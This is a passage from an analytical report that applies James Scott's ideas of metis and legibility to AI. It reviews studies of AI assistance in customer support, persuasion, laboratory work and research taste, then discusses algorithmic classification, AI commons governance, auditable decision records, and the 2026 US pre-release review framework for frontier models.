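The agents got the assistant at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the economists could compare each agent's progress with that of colleagues who didn't have it yet. Access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36 percent. The most skilled fifth showed no significant gain, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents without the assistant who had more than six months' experience.

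Some of that gain did not come from experts' tacit skill, since the assistant also linked to the company's technical documents and its ready-made sentences saved typing. Better evidence that agents picked up this skill comes from times when the software broke down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than before they had it, and that this effect grew with months of use. Agents who had often ignored the suggestions showed no such improvement. Breakdowns were rare, so these estimates are rough, and they cover only the length of a chat. The less skilled agents also began to write more like the skilled ones. The model therefore seems to have passed unwritten practice from experts to beginners without anyone putting it into rules.

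The assistant fell short of the experts on unfamiliar problems, where metis ought to count most, because it made no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic. That may be less true of newer models. But *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a more recent field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that weaker support agents again improved while customers rated the top fifth lower than before. Those top agents used the assistant less than others did and were more skeptical of it, so they had probably not become too dependent on it. The tool may have interrupted people who already had a good way of working.

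### Persuading strangers

Li puts persuasion among the human dealings that machines cannot master. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence, while professional fundraisers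 raised them by less than 7 pence.

Scott judged practical knowledge by whether it works, and by that test the AI has a skill, though it may not be the fundraiser's. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved, whether or not the claims were true. So the AI's lead came from quantity. Still, tying with coached champions at 55 words a message is expert performance and counts against the strong form of Li's claim.

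The result does not apply to his oncologist, because the participants were strangers and most talked for about a quarter of an hour. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again, typically ten months later, the AI's influence had also dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable.

Forty-three of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their own past conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but did not become significantly more persuasive. The AI had a skill that these experts could not learn from it, probably in part because nobody can type as fast as the AI produces text.

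### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices were randomly assigned to do laboratory work with or without help from language models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks, even though leading models had outscored experts on written tests about laboratory work. Hong and colleagues note that written tests leave out hands-on skill and don't show whether a beginner can get the relevant expertise out of a model.

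The trial tested whether mid-2025 models could pass on a skill in words, and they had little measurable success. The models may have lacked the tacit part of laboratory work, but the trial can't establish that. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may get good advice and be unable to carry it out. Similarly, reading a master carpenter's instructions isn't enough to make a beginner's joints fit, even though the carpenter has the skill.

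### Research taste

Experienced scientists often have a sense of which projects are worth doing but find it hard to justify. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models share this sense. AI safety researchers scored proposals that a model had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart. Other researchers would prefer the higher-scored proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred it 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

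With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even 60 percent is hard to distinguish from luck. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. The conditions also favored the humans, who could discuss a proposal before scoring it, while the models judged alone. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 reached 69 percent on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, and they think future models could close the gap.

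*IdeaTaste* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It finds that models resemble research communities more in what they read than in what they propose. Neither newer models nor richer background material closed the gap, and reviewers thought the proposals with no human counterpart were the least likely to succeed. But the reviewers were fallible. They rated one published human paper below two model-written proposals and guessed that an AI had written it.

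Both benchmarks measure agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the rejected proposals to see whether the experts were right. This is a weaker test than Scott's, which is whether the ship reaches its berth. The difficulty of checking outcomes also suggests why research taste might be harder to learn than customer support. A support chat usually ends within the hour, and the record shows whether the agent solved the problem. A research project can take years to prove worthwhile, and the ideas that a good scientist drops leave almost no record for a model to learn from.

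## Does Scott's case against planning apply to AI and its governance?

Governments and companies already use trained models to sort and manage people, whether or not those models have metis. Some governments also want to control how AI develops. Scott's argument applies differently to these two cases, because AI is the planner's tool in the first and what the planner wants to regulate in the second.

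### Sorting people by algorithm

In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), political scientist Henry Farrell and sociologist Marion Fourcade compare classification by bureaucracy with classification by machine learning. Clerks put people into a few fixed categories, such as married or single, so that a distant office can tax them or lend to them. A machine learning system can do the same job. If its developers supply past loans labeled "repaid" or "unpaid", it learns to label new applicants, and without labels it can sort cases into clusters of its own. Farrell and Fourcade call the practice of organizing social, economic and political life with such systems "high-tech modernism". They think it comes from the same wish for control as high modernism.

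Machine learning systems can use much finer categories than the planners Scott describes. Beckmann's assistants in the Prussian forest used colored nails to sort trees into five sizes, while Netflix divides its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities" and reassigns them as their choices change. Farrell and Fourcade grant that such systems discard less information than a bureaucracy does and pick up some tacit knowledge. This weakens Scott's complaint that planners know too little about the people they plan for.

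Scott also complained that the people subject to planning could not answer back, and Farrell and Fourcade see a new form of this problem. Their main example is US consumer credit. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely used sex, race and marital status, and they refused loans in poor and mostly Black neighborhoods, a practice called redlining. Anyone could see this on a map, and neighbors could protest together. After the law forbade explicit discrimination, lenders turned to individual scores, and some machine learning systems use signals as weak as a phone's average battery level. A rejected applicant is unlikely to guess that the battery mattered, and people with low batteries do not know one another. The system also records how people respond and reclassifies them without telling them.

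Farrell and Fourcade give examples but no measurements, and they may overrate the value of visibility, since redlining lasted for decades in plain view. The law can also make some reasons visible. American lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, at least on request, though an applicant could do little to dispute a reason like "low battery". Farrell and Fourcade's point about goals is harder to answer. A social media company's algorithm may describe each user in great detail and still serve only to keep people scrolling past advertisements, much as the planted forest served the treasury.

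### Who owns the know-how?

In May 2026 Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi widened the comparison in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define a social technology as a systematic means of reorganizing relationships among people, and they count markets, bureaucracies and democracy as earlier examples. They argue that a language model connects its users with the people who wrote its training text. Someone who asks a chatbot to word a letter to a landlord gets help from many people who once wrote such letters. The user seems to be dealing only with a machine, just as a shopper sees the food on the shelf but not the farmers who grew it.

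Farrell and Shalizi also think it is a mistake to see large models as future agents with their own interests. That claim is more debatable now that companies sell models as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, but the point about relationships doesn't depend on it.

Horning argues that if a model passes on other people's skill, its owner may be taking something from them. He quotes a passage in which Scott says states and large firms try to replace metis with formulas "legible only from the center". Scott argues that knowledge scattered among many people is hard to appropriate, so a firm that wants discipline and profit tries to do without it. Horning sees the same centralization of ability in the development of AI.

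The customer-support study shows how this can happen, but it also suggests that Scott's explanation needs amending. The company appropriated its best agents' metis without first turning it into formulas. The skill survived and beginners gained from it, but the company came to depend less on the people who had it. An experienced agent who asks for a raise has less bargaining power when recruits catch up so quickly.

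Horning doesn't expect metis to be captured completely. Following Scott, he predicts that workers will develop new informal practices to make AI systems appear to work, and that people misrepresented by the data will suffer in the meantime. If he is right, new metis will develop in work that isn't recorded, though a company could then try to record that work too.

### Legibility without standard categories

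Large organizations used to need standard categories because no office could read millions of individual accounts. Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, argue that language models can remove this limit. They borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's distinction between thin and thick description. A thin description records behavior without its context, usually as a number, while a thick one explains what the behavior means to the people involved. Economic statistics can show how much a family spent on a house, but not that they chose it to be near a grandmother. Hospitals track readmissions and length of stay, but these measures don't show whether patients can live as they want to afterwards. A language model could summarize what patients themselves say, at a scale no staff could manage.

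This position paper lists several unsolved problems, including how to preserve different interpretations of the same thing. For example, a thumbs-up signals approval in some countries and contempt in others, and a single model interpreting everyone's gestures might assign it the same meaning everywhere.

Even if the proposal works, it could leave people less protected from the state. When the French state insisted on French in official documents, people who spoke only a regional language came to depend on lawyers and notaries. A state whose computers could read Breton would have less reason to insist on French, but a language that officials can't read also protects its speakers. Scott thought old city quarters where a stranger needed a local guide gave similar protection, because rebels and rioters could use what the authorities did not know. The Dutch census did harm because it was accurate,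 and a more detailed one might have done more.

Better description therefore eases Scott's worry that planners are clumsy but adds to his worry that they are dangerous. The danger depends largely on who holds the descriptions and whether people can refuse to supply them. Language models can also make the state more legible to citizens, for example by helping them understand a tax form or a benefits letter.

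### Can a regulator know enough?

Opponents of AI regulation rarely cite Scott, and no prominent policy writer seems to have based a case against central regulation on his book. The closest is Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge, which implies that a national regulator can't know how a model affects every clinic, school and workshop that uses it, and so should leave most decisions to the people there.

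Adam Thierer, a fellow at a libertarian think tank, makes a different complaint in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*. He fears that companies out of political favor will have to withdraw their models at short notice because someone in the administration demands it. He is objecting to arbitrary power, and his objection would hold even if the officials knew everything.

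Hayek's argument is strong against detailed rules on how to use AI, but much weaker against testing a model before its release. A few companies make the most capable models, and each gives all its customers much the same product. If a model can find security holes in a bank's software, it can do so wherever it is used. Central testers can discover that ability, much as they can check a drug for toxicity, although they can't foresee everything people will do with the model.

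### Governing AI as a commons

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, uses Scott's account of metis to argue that state regulation is insufficient by itself, but he wants communities, not markets, to make up for what it lacks. He starts from Ostrom's research on villages that managed their own pastures and irrigation, and argues that groups could manage data, computing power, models, energy, and shared knowledge such as benchmarks in the same way. Copying a dataset doesn't use it up, but somebody has to clean, document, and host it, and that labor can run short.

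One of his examples is a group of hospitals whose patient records must stay on site. In federated learning, each hospital trains a shared model on its own records and sends out only its parameter changes, which the group then combines. The hospitals know who belongs to the group and can check who contributes. But if one of them sends corrupted changes, the others can do little except expel it, whereas Ostrom found that lasting commons usually have milder penalties to try first.

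Garrido-Merchán acknowledges other weaknesses. A company can publish a model's parameters while keeping the training data and computing power to itself, which critics call openwashing. Rich firms can also use a shared benchmark heavily and do little to maintain it. He concludes that a commons lasts only if it covers several of these resources together, though he bases this on his reading of the cases and not on a measured comparison.

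The link to metis is weaker here than in Ostrom's villages, where the herders could see the grass thinning and would go hungry if it failed. Hospitals are in a similar position if a model misreads their patients. But if a group publishes a model that strangers use to break into other people's computers, the harm falls outside the group, and its members may get no warning from their own experience. Ostrom's principles allow for larger bodies around the local ones, so a data commons could exist alongside a national test for dangerous abilities.

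### Risks without local experts

There may be no local knowledge to respect when it comes to the gravest risks. Alexander made this point in his 2017 review to explain why he had more hope for rationalist work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) than for rationalist self-help. He joked that nobody has a centuries-old peasant tradition of preventing human extinction, so researchers who start from scratch aren't arrogantly replacing one.

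He was defending a field of research, not a regulator, and planners have no long-tested knowledge of extinction either. In his last chapter, Scott advises people acting in ignorance to take small steps, prefer reversible ones and expect surprises. This favors releasing an AI model to a few users first. It gives no general support to leaving developers alone, because nobody could reverse an extinction. Since 2017, the people who train, test and attack models every day have also gained practical experience that a regulator would be foolish to ignore.

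### Records that outsiders can read

Metis can also shield an institution from scrutiny. Suppose an insurer uses AI to deny a claim. One model reads the file, another program searches for documents, a set of rules limits what both can see, and an employee clicks "approve". Tallam (2026), in *The Khipu Problem*, argues that an institution can keep every log of such a decision and still be unable to explain it later, when nobody remembers how the parts worked together. Khipus are the knotted cords on which the Inca kept records, and many of them have outlasted the practice of reading them.

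Tallam, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, proposes a strict standard. An outsider such as a judge must be able to recover from the records alone, "without relying on tacit local memory", who made the request and on whose authority, what evidence the system could and couldn't see, which software ran, and what the outcome was. A reviewer can look for a missing document, and the parties can dispute a document's role if it is unclear. But if the records don't even show which steps belonged to the same decision, Tallam would have the institution block the action or limit what the system may do.

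In this case legibility helps the person whose claim the insurer denied. But the paper reports no trial of the idea, and its own analogy suggests that the standard may be too strict. Specialists had to learn to read a khipu, and judges and auditors also rely on training that no file contains. Tallam partly accepts this by arguing that institutions must preserve the practice of reading as well as the records.

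### Scott's four conditions applied to AI

Scott's conditions for a disaster can be applied to a government that controls AI and to a company that makes it. The choice of cases and the verdicts below are this report's own.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary" framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Anthropic models returned on July 1. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration completed the framework in early August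 but did not publish it.

In *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal site Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers. He works for the Center for American Progress, a liberal critic of the administration, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

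The framework was still secret in November. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for its release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the administration withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page text of the framework.

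| Scott's condition | US access to models before release | A leading AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative ordering | Partly met, for models but not for citizens | Largely met, for users and recorded work |
| High-modernist ideology | Hardly met | Partly met |
| Authoritarian state using its full power | Partly met | Not met by the company itself |
| Civil society too weak to resist | Not met | Not met |

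Before officials can review models, they have to decide which ones count. A contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* calls defining a "covered frontier model" the order's most difficult provision. Even a perfect definition would only classify the products of a few companies, a far smaller intervention than resettling a population. There is also little sign of a grand design like those of Scott's planners, who had detailed pictures of the society they wanted. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes interventions in one company after another without clear rules.

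The condition about state power is harder to judge. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the order continues a style of government that relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff of a nominally independent AI center in the Commerce Department were reporting informally to a White House office. But Anthropic's models were back within three weeks, and the company has been fighting the government in court over a separate attempt to label it a supply chain risk. Senators, journalists and think tanks have objected openly. Protect Democracy's lawsuit has so far produced very little, but nobody could have brought such a suit against Soviet collectivization.

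Scott's theory therefore doesn't predict the kind of disaster he describes here. The main complaint about this system is that the public can't read the government's rules, so it needs to be more legible, at least to the public. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise in which officials keep the dangerous details of their tests classified but publish a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them.

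A company such as OpenAI is a different case. It holds records of how a vast number of people write and work. Farrell and Shalizi, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, trace the beliefs of many founders and funders of generative AI to 1990s science fiction about a sudden break in history, and they mock forecasts that AI will dissolve old institutions and leave only progress. This outlook is close to high modernism. But AI companies also release products in stages and change them when customers complain, which Le Corbusier would not have done with his plan for Moscow. They have no police, and dissatisfied customers can cancel, although employees whose boss has installed the system and job applicants whom it scores cannot.

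By Scott's reasoning, the danger would grow if a company and a government worked together, with the company supplying the knowledge and vision and the government supplying the force. In June 2026 the government and Anthropic were opponents, which offers some protection, but opposing the government can bring penalties. The Center for American Progress recounts that the government penalized Anthropic for trying to negotiate the terms of its contract for classified work, and that OpenAI signed its own contract with the Defense Department the next day.
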